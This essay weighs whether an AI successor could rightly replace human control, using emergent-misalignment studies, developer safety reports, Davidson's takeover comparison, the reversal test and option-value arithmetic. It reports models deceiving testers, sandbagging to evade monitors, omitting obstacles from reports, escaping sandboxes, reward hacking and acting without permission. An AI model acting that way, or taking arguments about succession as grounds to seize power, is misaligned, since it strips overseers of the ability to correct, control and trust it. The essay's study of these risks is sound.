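Training an AI on one subject can change how it behaves on many others. Jan Betley and colleagues found this when they further trained language models on examples of insecure computer code. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), such a model can become broadly misaligned on open-ended questions about power, harm and society. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment". The retrained model can still refuse harmful requests, which distinguishes emergent misalignment from an ordinary jailbreak, where someone tricks a model into granting a request it should refuse.

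Other researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. They found it in three model families and could cause it with a very small adjustment to a model's internal settings.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment was broad but uneven, so a model could do much worse on some questions than on others. The model's internal activity before the extra training helped predict which ones. They also varied the training schedule, but no schedule they tried improved overall behaviour without the model learning the task less well.

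These experiments show that trainers can change far more about an AI than they meant to. The researchers used bad examples on purpose, so the results aren't evidence that ordinary training makes AIs malicious. The unevenness also makes a possible successor harder to test, because a test with the wrong questions could miss the damage.

### What developers find in their own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic publish safety reports with their major models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

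But Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI looks for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Astra has more control over this reasoning than Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade their monitors, it could underperform on purpose without getting caught.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse in some ways. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but dropped the plan in late September, as the company confirmed (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside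 tools when this could be unsafe.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at completing tasks instead of stopping early. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. Jain said the model did worse in two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report didn't name them, so outsiders can't tell how large the decline was.

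In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The model also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested.

Anthropic has reported that, in tests, its newer models break out of a "sandbox", a closed environment meant to keep an AI away from other systems, much less often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the tests. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and wrote more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which an AI could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2,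 the newest, in 3.1%.

However, Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. The fall from 39% to 3.1% could mean that the newest model respects boundaries, or it could partly reflect the model recognising when it is being tested.

Models from different developers also behave very differently. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a comparison by Gray Swan, an AI security company, that found reward hacking rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. General claims about the values of "AI" should therefore specify which models they cover.

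### What current models can reveal about a successor

These results show that developers can greatly change how an AI behaves, and that newer models don't always behave better. They reveal much less about what a far more capable AI would do with lasting control.

Tests measure an AI's conduct, and the same conduct can come from different aims. Running more tests may not help. A thousand tests would almost certainly expose an AI with bad aims if it recognised only half of them, but they would be no better than one test if it recognised them all. No test can give an AI real power over everyone and then take that power back.

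Anthropic acknowledges some of these limits. In its *Risk Report* (2026), it says its current models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it hasn't noticed. But it warns that a model's inclinations might change suddenly as models grow, and that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It has also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing the August risk report, says the company did this because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

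Those ratings are for AI that people can still monitor, retrain and withdraw. People couldn't do any of these things to a successor with lasting control, so a low risk from today's models doesn't imply a low risk from succession.

### Davidson's argument about takeovers

We also cannot test how a human would behave with absolute power, though history contains some discouraging examples. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares an AI that seizes the world with a human who uses AI to do the same. He leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad, though he calls the piece a rough research note.

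Davidson first compares the average human with the average AI. Evolution rewarded humans for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does. Trainers reward AIs for being helpful, honest and kind, and can watch them far more closely than any society watches its members. Davidson thinks this is why current models are nicer, more patient and more honest than people, and he expects future AIs to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

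Davidson's premise about training is weaker than it sounds, because trainers can only reward an AI for *appearing* kind and honest. He concedes that, as AIs become superhuman, people may increasingly reward trickery by accident. He also assumes that trainers can monitor an AI's thinking, which OpenAI has since found harder to do with GPT-6 Astra.

Even if he is right about averages, the average human and the average AI probably wouldn't seize power. Those that did would be unusual, and this can reverse the ranking. As an illustration, suppose that people's aims average 50, where higher is better, with a standard deviation of 10. AIs' aims average 60 with a standard deviation of 30, because people know much less about what training will produce. If only those who score below 40 seize power, about 16% of humans and 25% of AIs would do so.

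If the scores follow a bell curve, the average of the scores below the cut-off is μ − σ × φ(z) ÷ Φ(z). Here μ is the overall average, σ is the standard deviation, z is (40 − μ) ÷ σ, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z.

- Humans who seize power: 50 − 10 × 0.242 ÷ 0.159 ≈ 35
- AIs that seize power: 60 − 30 × 0.319 ÷ 0.252 ≈ 22

AIs are better on average, but those that seize power are worse, because AIs' aims vary widely and some are extremely bad.

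Davidson draws a graph of this kind but explains why it is misleading. He argues that whether someone seizes power depends less on their ultimate aims than on their restraint, meaning their willingness to cooperate and to respect law, property and other people's freedom. An AI that sincerely wants everyone to flourish might still take over if it thought it could do more good that way.

Suppose the least restrained 16% of humans and 25% of AIs seize power. If restraint is unrelated to aims, their aims will be as good as everyone else's, so the averages stay at 50 and 60. If restraint is perfectly correlated with good aims, the averages fall by the full 15 and 38 points. For correlations in between, the averages fall in proportion to the correlation.

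| Correlation between restraint and good aims | Average aims of humans who seize power | Average aims of AIs that seize power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 46 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 42 | 41 |
| 1 | 35 | 22 |

The ranking flips only when the correlation exceeds about 0.44. The correlation may also differ between humans and AIs. Davidson expects human usurpers to be unusually self-obsessed and manipulative, while engineers might fail to make an AI accept correction but still manage to give it good aims. With a correlation of 0.8 for humans and 0.3 for AIs, the averages would be about 38 for humans and 49 for AIs, which puts the AI ahead again.

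Nobody has measured either correlation. Experiments on emergent misalignment give some reason to fear that the correlation is high for AIs, since training that damaged a model in one respect also damaged it in others. But the damage was uneven, so an AI could perhaps lose its restraint and keep most of its decency.

### Sadism, competence and productivity

Davidson thinks humans are more likely than AIs to do evil out of sadism or revenge. An AI that cared only about something strange would have no wish to hurt anyone, and developers will try not to encourage cruelty. The greater risk of cruelty from a human could outweigh a human's better average aims. For example, if the scores are the value of the future each ruler would create, a human usurper with a 90% chance of creating a future worth 35 and a 10% chance of creating a deliberately cruel one worth −200 would have an expected value of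 0.9 × 35 − 0.1 × 200 = 11.5, below the AI's 22.

Davidson notes that cruelty is often a means to power, so a ruler who already has everything may have less reason for it. An AI could also cause vast suffering without enjoying it, by running miserable digital workers or by carrying out threats against rivals.

Davidson argues that an AI able to seize the world would have to be extremely clever, and that its competence would help it avoid hugely damaging blunders, for example in dealing with threats or dangerous technologies. He thinks this matters a great deal. But a human usurper would have capable AI too, and he accepts that a human who followed its advice could do equally well. Competence also helps only if the AI's aims are decent. If they are worthless, a clumsy AI that leaves half the galaxy untouched may do less harm than an efficient one.

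Training for productivity is one reason to worry about the values of an AI successor. Davidson expects a growing share of training to consist of automatically scored games, software engineering and AI research. Such training could instil drives to make progress every minute, write well-organised code and avoid anything the task doesn't require. These drives are useful in a programmer, but an AI that took over with them might spend most of the future on projects that benefit nobody.

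GPT-6.1 Astra fits this worry because it became better at finishing tasks and worse at staying within its limits. It is only one model, though, and OpenAI was still planning to investigate the cause of the decline. Davidson suggests that companies could train AI programmers in simulated firms with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grade the AIs on honesty and kindness. Even without this change, he expects AIs to get some training in kindness, so he thinks they would waste large parts of the future but still create a lot of value.

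Davidson has shown that an AI takeover wouldn't obviously be worse than a human one. His conclusion that it would probably be less bad depends on guesses about how training shapes an AI's aims, and later evidence has been mixed.

### Three different comparisons

Even if Davidson is right, it doesn't follow that people should welcome AI succession. His argument compares an AI usurper with a human one, but most people who oppose succession want to keep ordinary human control, in which many people share power.

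| Comparison | What people know | Which is probably better |
|---|---|---|
| Human takeover or AI takeover | A good deal about past dictators, nothing about AI rulers | Unclear |
| Ordinary human control or AI takeover | The human record, and that the AI lacked restraint | Human control |
| Ordinary human control or a tested handover | The human record, and how AIs behave in tests | Depends on the AI and the tests |

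Under ordinary human control, no takeover selects for the least restrained people, although politics does tend to attract the ambitious. On the illustrative scale, ordinary control is worth 50 if it is about as good as the average person's aims. An AI that seized power would be better only if the correlation between restraint and good aims were below about 0.26. That is possible, but an AI's willingness to ignore everyone's objections to its rule is a reason to doubt that its values are good.

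The risk of a human coup lowers the expected value of ordinary control only in proportion to the coup's likelihood. If ordinary control is worth 50 without a coup and 35 with one, a 10% chance of a coup lowers its expected value to 48.5.

In a tested handover, selection could raise the AI successor's expected score. If perfect tests accepted only AIs with scores above 80, the average successor would score 60 + 38 = 98. The wide spread of scores that makes AI usurpers so dangerous would be an advantage here, because people would be choosing from the best AIs. Someone can therefore believe without contradiction that an AI takeover would be terrible and that a careful handover would be wonderful.

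But nobody has carried out such a handover or knows whether the average AI's aims would be better than the average human's. A high score could even be a bad sign if the AIs with the best results were simply the best at recognising when they were being tested. Any handover would also have to meet conditions like the ones Bentham's Bulldog proposes, and current AIs don't come close to meeting all of them.

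### Risks that both sides share

Misuse, reckless competition and moral error could each ruin the future, whether humans or an AI successor led it. Anyone who cites one of these risks as a reason to prefer one of the two futures should show that the risk is smaller in that future.

Faulty training is also a risk in both futures, since the human-led one would rely on AIs similar to the successor for advice, research and defence. Evidence that developers struggle to control what AIs learn therefore counts against both, but more heavily against succession, because people could not replace a faulty successor as they could a faulty adviser.

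Shared risks can also make the choice matter less. If a human-led future is worth 16 and a successor's future 20, but both face a 50% risk of a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value, their expected values are 8 and 10. The successor's lead falls from 4 to 2, and reducing the shared risk would do more good than choosing the better ruler.

### Why nobody has a credible overall probability

No single figure for the chance of value failure, such as 30% under humans or 40% under AI, deserves much trust.

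No AI has ever ruled a civilisation, so people cannot calculate a failure rate from past cases and have to multiply guesses instead. A handover ends in value failure if training goes wrong, tests miss the fault, and the resulting aims are bad enough to waste most of the future. If reasonable people could put the probability of each step anywhere between 10% and 90%, the overall probability could be anywhere between 0.1% and 73%.

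The developers don't have precise figures either, even for the far easier question of how dangerous their current models are. Anthropic rates risk in words such as "low", and in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz describes the company's judgments about small increases in risk as "a function of vibes". He still tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low.

People also disagree about population ethics, and therefore about which futures count as failures, so two forecasters who expected the same events could give opposite answers about which risk is greater.

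The probabilities also depend on human choices. An AI from a developer whose models cheat in half of their tests poses a different risk from one whose developer's models rarely cheat. A handover next year would be far riskier than one after decades of research. A democracy with strong safeguards is less likely to suffer a coup than a country whose leader already controls the courts. A single probability for "AI" or "humans" would average over these cases.

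People can still judge particular proposals without working out the overall odds. If a company asked to put one of today's models permanently in charge, they could refuse because the company couldn't rule out that the model had behaved well in tests only because it recognised them.

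## The reversal test: is it bias to ask more of AI than of humans?

Some people would refuse an AI successor even if they were convinced its future would be just as good as the human-led one. They might demand that the AI's future be worth 12 when the human-led one would be worth 8. Supporters of succession often call this prejudice. Philosophers can check such charges with a test from a debate about making people more intelligent.

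### Status quo bias

People often prefer an option because they already have it. Experimenters once gave each student either a decorated mug or a large chocolate bar, chosen at random, then offered a swap. About half the students should have preferred the other gift, but roughly 90% kept what they had.

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) cite this experiment and a survey of Californian electricity customers. About 60% of those with a very reliable supply wanted to keep it, and fewer than 6% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. But of the customers with the less reliable service, 58% preferred to keep it, and fewer than 6% wanted to pay for the better one.

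Bostrom and Ord use "status quo bias" to mean the mistake of judging an option better because it is already in place. They suspected that this mistake explained much of the opposition to safe technology for raising human intelligence, so they suggested asking opponents whether it would be good to lower everyone's intelligence instead. Nearly all would say no. They must then believe that today's level is better than anything slightly above or below it, which would be a surprising coincidence.

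Under the reversal test, someone who thinks a change in either direction would be bad needs to explain why the present position is best. If they can't, they are probably biased towards the status quo.

The test doesn't always favour change. If everyone became four inches taller, people would have to redesign clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit, so it is reasonable to leave height alone. People can also pass the test by welcoming the opposite change. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to parents choosing their children's genes, but he also seems to think that parents should have less influence over their children than they do now. The US President's Council on Bioethics did worse, because it worried about longer human lives, said that it wouldn't want shorter ones either, and then dropped the subject.

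### If an AI civilisation came first

Intelligence can rise or fall in small steps, but replacing humans with AI has no obvious opposite, because humans are already in charge. Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test for quantities that vary continuously, and they accept that it is less conclusive for very large changes. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is less widely useful than they thought. To apply it to succession, we have to start instead from a world where AI is already in charge and consider replacing it with humans.

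Suppose AIs have run a flourishing civilisation for 10,000 years, and its future is worth 8. A ship full of humans arrives. If the AIs gave them control, the humans would also make a future worth 8. Should the humans replace the AIs?

| Should an equally good AI replace humans? | Should equally good humans replace an AI? | What the answers reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | A preference for whatever exists, or a belief that change is costly |
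| No | Yes | A preference for humans |
| Yes | No | A preference for AI |
| It doesn't matter | It doesn't matter | Only the value of the future counts |

Many people would probably answer no to both questions. It seems wrong to push aside a thriving civilisation for another that is no better, even if the newcomers are human. People who answer this way may have status quo bias, or a good reason to keep whatever exists. People who would put humans in charge either way favour humans rather than the status quo, so they need a different defence.

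The swap can also separate these two preferences in people who have both. Suppose someone wants the AI's future to be 4 points better before it may replace humans. Let c be the part of that margin due to a reluctance to change, and s the part due to a preference for humans, so c + s = 4. In the swapped world, the reluctance to change counts against the humans but the preference for humans still favours them, so the humans' future must be better by c − s.

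- If this person also wants a margin of 4 from the humans, then c is 4 and s is 0. They are only reluctant to change.
- If they would let equally good humans take over, then c and s are both 2.
- If they would let humans take over even at a loss of 4 points, then c is 0 and s is 4. They only prefer humans.

The numbers are illustrative, and the method assumes that the change would have the same downsides and risks in both directions. The exercise is still useful to anyone who feels that an AI should have to be better than humans but isn't sure why.

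The swap can also expose the opposite bias. Someone who would replace humans with a mediocre AI, but would be horrified if mediocre humans replaced a good AI civilisation, asks less of AI than of humans.

### The double reversal test

People can pass the reversal test by arguing that the change itself would be too costly or too risky, so Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test, which they explain with a story.

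1. A poison gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. It will cause mild brain damage.
2. Scientists offer a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. People should surely take it.
3. Many years later, the poison starts to disappear. The therapy is permanent, so people will gradually become more intelligent than they were before the disaster.
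4. People could prevent this by pouring more poison into the water, but that would be absurd.

If it would be absurd to go back, the more intelligent society must be better than the old one. In that case the therapy would have been a good idea even if nobody had been poisoned.

In a similar story about succession, a pandemic leaves the survivors too few and too ill to run a civilisation. They put an AI in charge because the only alternative is collapse. A century later the human population has recovered, and people could displace the AI and govern as well as they did before. (Strictly speaking, an AI that people can displace doesn't have lasting control, but the story only works if they have the choice.) Should they displace it?

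If the AI's future and the human-led one are both worth 8, displacing the AI gains nothing, and a struggle for control could do a lot of damage. If the AI's future is worth 12, displacing it would also lose 4 points. Many people would leave such an AI in charge. If they would refuse the same AI today, when humans are healthy, they seem to be favouring whoever happens to be in charge.

They have a good answer, though. Bostrom and Ord say that the double reversal test already accounts for transition costs and risk. It does in the poison story, because the change to a more intelligent society still lies ahead when the poison disappears, so anyone who lets it happen accepts the upheaval and the uncertainty. In the succession story, the change to AI rule is over by the time humans recover. People have already lived through the upheaval and watched the AI govern for a century. They can sensibly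 keep that AI without believing that people today should accept the same upheaval and risk.

Taking back control also wouldn't be absurd the way poisoning the water would be. Democracies sometimes give their governments emergency powers in wartime, and citizens expect those powers to end afterwards even if the government used them well.

It might also matter who makes the decision. People who had grown up under the AI would probably be used to it and might not want to govern themselves. Some people who adapt their preferences to what they can get come to prefer their own subjugation. Nebel (2015) argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that this preference is irrational, because the nature of domination gives people reasons not to want it. So we can't conclude that the AI's rule is good just because people born under it are content.

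### Human descendants with very different values

The economist Robin Hanson is associated with another version of the charge. Each generation lets its descendants inherit the world without testing them first, even though their values may be very different. A medieval bishop would have been appalled by most Europeans' current views on religion, sex and authority, but few people think he should have been able to disinherit them. If we let human descendants change the world's values, why should AI descendants have to prove themselves first?

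This version suits the reversal test better because values can change by any amount. People who oppose AI succession often say that it would change values too much. We can then ask whether it would be better if human values changed less than they do now. A few people might like to keep today's values forever, and they would pass the test. Most people would hate that idea, so they need to explain why the amount of change between human generations is about right.

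Suppose each generation keeps 97% of the values of the one before, and a generation lasts 25 years. After 1,000 years, or 40 generations, people would keep about 30% of today's values (0.97^40). An AI that shared half of today's values would be about as close to our values as our descendants in 575 years. On these illustrative numbers, it would be odd to be horrified by the AI but not by those descendants.

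One reply is that human values might not drift without limit. Half of them might come from human nature and would not change unless people redesigned themselves. Then even our distant descendants would share at least half of our values, while an AI might share far fewer. This reply depends on facts about human nature that nobody knows very well, but it passes the test because it explains why one kind of change is more dangerous than the other.

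Another reply is that the reasons for a change matter more than its size. Many people stopped supporting slavery because they heard good arguments or listened to people who had been enslaved. If an AI has strange values because its trainers accidentally rewarded cheating, that change is worse even if it is no larger. But human values also change through propaganda and fashion, so anyone who gives this reply should worry about those changes too.

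The best reply, I think many readers will feel, is simply that children are the only way for a human-led future to continue.

If the next generation were not allowed to inherit the world, nobody would be left to run it, so the baseline for judging them is close to an empty future. People who refuse an AI successor still have human descendants, which makes the human-led future the baseline for AI. Comparing each successor with what would happen without it therefore sets a higher bar for AI than for children, without bias. But this only justifies requiring AI to match the human-led future, and requiring it to do better needs a further argument.

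### Costs, risks and people already alive

The most ordinary reason to want more than parity is that change is disruptive. The United States might be better off with metric units, but the disruption of switching could outweigh the benefits. Succession could be far more disruptive, for example if people resisted it or if institutions that took centuries to build stopped working. This reason passes the reversal test because it would also count against replacing a good AI civilisation with a human one.

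However, the margin it supports may be small. Suppose we lost as much value in a handover as civilisation produces in 50 years. If the future lasted a million years, that would be 0.005% of the total. Bostrom and Ord make the same point about enhancement, where people would bear the losses once and keep the benefits permanently.

People can use an example from Nebel to check whether the expense and disruption of switching are their real reason for asking more of AI. He imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right without any expense or disruption. Every sign would change overnight, and every driver would wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would say Britain then has no reason to stay on the left. If a genie could make a handover to AI equally painless and you would still want the AI to be 4 points better, expense and disruption aren't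 your main reason.

Risk is probably a better reason to ask more of AI. People have thousands of years of evidence about human government and none about AI government. Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty alone doesn't favour the status quo, because things may also turn out better than expected. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour. Uncertainty counts against a change only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains.

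The parity bar already includes those losses and gains, since it compares expected values. Someone who wants an extra margin for risk has to argue that comparing averages isn't enough, perhaps because nobody could reverse a bad handover. That argument passes the reversal test if they apply it to whichever side the evidence shows is riskier. In the swapped world, the AIs have governed well for 10,000 years and handing control to humans is the risky choice, so someone worried about risk should want the AIs to stay. If they would still hand control to the humans, their demand for an extra margin is based on something other than risk.

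People already alive also have claims. They might lose their power, their livelihoods or even their lives in a succession, and the later existence of equally happy beings would be little comfort to them. Person-affecting views give these claims extra weight. This objection passes the reversal test too, provided that people apply it evenly. If the AIs in the swapped world are moral patients, they have claims against the arriving humans.

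But it protects particular individuals, so it doesn't support a rule that humans must control the world in the year 3000. It is also much weaker against a handover that leaves everyone alive and comfortable. Living people may have a right to be asked even then, but Bostrom and Ord set rights aside, so their test can't show whether a handover would violate that right.

### Cohen's reasons to keep what exists

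Even if a change were free, safe and harmless to everyone alive, some people would be sad to see something good replaced by something slightly better. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought they could be right. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when people could replace it with something of greater value. He argues in part that people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value it contains.

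Nebel illustrates this with the biblical story of Job. God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten more children. Job may love the new children, but they don't make up for the loss of the first ones, and wouldn't even if they were cleverer and kinder. Similarly, Nebel says, you wouldn't be better off in love if someone with slightly better qualities replaced your partner.

Nebel uses Cohen's principle to argue that status quo bias can be fully rational. If existing things of value deserve protection, losing one is worse than failing to gain another that is equally good. People who oppose both raising and lowering intelligence can then say that either change would damage something valuable that already exists, such as their way of life. Nebel considers this only a partial defense, because the benefits of change can outweigh the reason to keep what exists.

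A conservative seems inconsistent in preferring humans to AIs if humans exist, and AIs to humans if AIs exist. Nebel replies that these preferences depend on different starting points, so nobody has to hold both at once. A follower of Cohen should therefore be just as protective of the AI civilisation when the human ship arrives. This is the pattern in the first row of the table, and Cohen's principle gives a reason for what might otherwise look like bias.

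This reason can be disputed. Nebel says he hasn't given a new argument for the principle, and a strict utilitarian will reject it. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who care only about value can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. If this is right, humanity's history makes the human-led future more valuable, raising it from, say, 8 to 9. An AI successor would then need to reach 9 for parity, and people shouldn't add a further margin for the same history, because that would count it twice.

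Cohen's principle also supports human control less than it seems to. It gives a strong reason not to destroy living people, languages and cities, but an AI successor could preserve all of these. Self-government is also a valuable existing practice, so losing it would be some reason against AI succession. But a human-led future with advanced AI might also eliminate much of today's culture within a few decades. Anyone who uses Cohen's principle to require that an AI-led future be better by some margin should also require a margin from humans who want to remake the world.

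### Williams and the human point of view

The philosopher Bernard Williams defends a preference for humans. In *The Human Prejudice*, he argues that the universe has no point of view from which humans matter more or less than other creatures, but they matter more *to us*. When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they rush to help without checking how rational or self-aware the victims are. Williams thinks that "it's a human being" is reason enough to help.

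Critics compare favouring humans to racism. Williams replies that racists who have to justify themselves usually fall back on false claims, for example about intelligence, while people who favour humans don't seem to need any such claim. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, discusses Julian Savulescu's objection that a racist could also treat race as a basic reason and offer no further justification. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and that Williams admitted the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans is unprejudiced. This is fair to Williams, but Savulescu still has a decent point, because a preference doesn't become acceptable just by being basic.

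Williams also attacks the idea that we should judge everything as an impartial observer would. Someone who took in all the suffering in the world, he says, would find it an unendurable nightmare and want to destroy the planet. This argument works best against people who care only about suffering, because an observer who also took in all the happiness might well want the planet to continue.

In Williams's most relevant example, benevolent aliens are much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that they need to be in charge and that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they plan to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their customs. Some humans want to collaborate on principle, while others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters are appealing to loyalty to one's species, an ethical idea that people already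 have.

Williams then supposes the wise aliens conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Collaborators who have given up all special concern for humans might have to agree. If they hesitated, they couldn't be sure they weren't giving in to what they themselves would call a prejudice. He writes that the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

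If we replace the aliens with AIs, this becomes an argument about succession. A person who follows Williams would favour humans in both worlds, whoever was there first, so their preference isn't status quo bias and the reversal test doesn't count against it. But AIs loyal to their own kind could give the same reason for favouring AIs, and nothing in Williams's argument would make them wrong. His argument can therefore explain why humans should resist succession, but it can't show that a human-led future is better from an impartial point of view. Williams would agree, because he doesn't think there is such a point of view.

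Loyalty also doesn't determine how much better an AI would have to be. Grau argues that being human can matter morally, but he doesn't try to settle when or how much. Someone could be loyal enough to refuse an AI worth 9 and still accept one worth 80. Williams himself was wary of group loyalty, because people have often used it to justify lies and violence.

### When a demand for superiority fails the test

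Suppose someone requires an AI's future to be 4 points better than the human-led one. They claim no special loyalty to humans, and good evidence shows that the AI is no riskier than humans. A genie also guarantees that nobody alive would lose anything from the change and that existing cultures would survive. If this person still wants the 4 points, their only remaining reason is the belief that a future is worse because it isn't human.

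They can't hold this belief and also accept that the two futures are equally good. They could reply that the human-led future contains something valuable that the comparison left out, such as a certain kind of friendship or humour. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the estimate of each future's value. An AI future that contained the same thing would deserve the same credit.

The reversal test therefore undermines a demand for superiority based only on the successor not being human. It doesn't undermine demands based on risk, losses from the transition or attachment, but each of these reasons justifies only a margin in proportion to its strength. If someone put their losses from the transition at 0.1 points and their attachment at 1, they could ask for a margin of 1.1 but would need another reason to ask for 4.

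The test also can't show that any actual AI reaches parity. The AI civilisation in the swapped world is worth 8 by stipulation, just as Bostrom and Ord stipulate that their gene therapy is safe. It may be prejudice to reject a successor that reaches parity because it is an AI, but we would still need to check that it does.

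## Why the bar might stand above equality: uncertainty and irreversibility

A judge with no preference for humans and no dislike of change could still refuse a successor whose future looked slightly better than the human-led one. She might want to learn more before doing something she could never undo, or she might suspect that the successor looked better than it was.

### The value of keeping the choice open

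People who keep control can still hand it over later, but a handover may be final. This is why Paul Christiano preferred an aligned AI even to a successor that was probably good. He saw no sign that people would know which kinds of life are worth creating by the time they could build such an AI. He also pointed out that they get to build it only once, so experience would never correct their wishful thinking.

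Environmental economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the concept in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that people can preserve or clear for farming. They know what the crops would be worth, but not what the forest is worth.

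Suppose they leave the forest alone for now and then learn its value. Clearing it at that point gives them 140 in total, whatever they learn. Keeping it gives them 320 if it contains very useful genetic information, but only 60 if it doesn't. By waiting, they can therefore get 320 in the good case and 140 in the bad one. If they clear the forest immediately, they can never get the 320, and if they promise to preserve it forever, they may be stuck with the 60.

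A handover can work in the same way. Suppose a successor has a 25% chance of creating a future worth 40 and a 75% chance of creating one worth 0. Humans have an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and their future is worth 10 if they do. If they wait, they will find out which kind of successor they have.

| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the successor forever | 0.8 × 10 | 8 |
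| Hand over now | 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 0 | 10 |
| Wait, then hand over only if the successor is good | 0.8 × (0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 10) | 14 |

The successor is above parity, since 10 is more than 8, but handing over now would still be a mistake. Waiting is the best choice unless the chance of surviving the wait is below about 57%, because 0.57 × 17.5 is about 10.

This reasoning doesn't require a cautious temperament. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the value of learning as the difference between choosing after the facts are known and choosing on averages. If A is the value of the successor's future, B is the value of a surviving humanity's, and E stands for an expected value, this is:

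E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

For people who survive the wait, the first term is 17.5 and the second is 10, so learning is worth 7.5 to them. Before the wait, when they have an 80% chance of surviving, it is worth 6. Fisher shows that this value is never negative, even for people who don't mind risk. That makes sense, because people can always ignore useless information.

Waiting can still be a bad idea overall. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning to people who have waited from the net value of waiting. In the example, learning raises the value of keeping humans in charge from 8 to 14, a gain of 6. But waiting is only 4 better than handing over now, which is worth 10.

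### How far option value raises the bar

Let q be the chance that this kind of successor is worth 40. An immediate handover is then worth 40q, while waiting is worth 0.8 × (40q + 10 × (1 − q)), or 8 + 24q. The two are equal when q is 0.5, where the successor's average value is 20. The bar for an immediate handover is therefore two and a half times the parity bar.

| Chance of surviving the wait | Value of the human-led future | Average the successor needs for an immediate handover |
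|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 | 33 |
| 80% | 8 | 20 |
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 20% | 2 | 2.4 |

People should ask for far more than parity if they can wait safely, but hardly more in an emergency. The margin also depends on how uncertain the value of the successor's future is. If everyone knew that it would be worth exactly 10, they would learn nothing by waiting and should hand over immediately rather than risk a catastrophe first.

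Any margin added to the parity bar for option value should depend on the risks of waiting and on what people could find out by waiting, so a fixed margin would be a mistake.

### Whether people would learn anything, and act on it

The example assumes that waiting reveals what the successor is like. If it revealed nothing, those who survived would face the same choice as before, between two futures that each average 10. Waiting would then be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, less than the 10 from handing over now. The OECD makes the same point about forests, where delay gains nothing if people can't find out what they don't know.

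Partial learning may be enough. Suppose people develop tests that pass 90% of good successors and 20% of bad ones, and hand over only if the successor passes. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × (0.225 × 40 + 0.625 × 10) = 12.2. Here 0.225 is the chance that the successor is good and passes, and 0.625 is the chance that it fails. (If it is bad and passes, people end up with 0.)

Bentham's Bulldog writes that in 500 years people will surely either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead, and he expects an answer fairly soon after advanced AI arrives. One of his reasons is that a misaligned superintelligence would probably have killed or disempowered everyone if it could. But people can get this evidence only by taking the risk they wanted to learn about. It is also weak evidence about an AI that would wait until it had more power. His suggestion to hand over more as the evidence improves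 is better, because people can then learn from small mistakes before a large one becomes possible.

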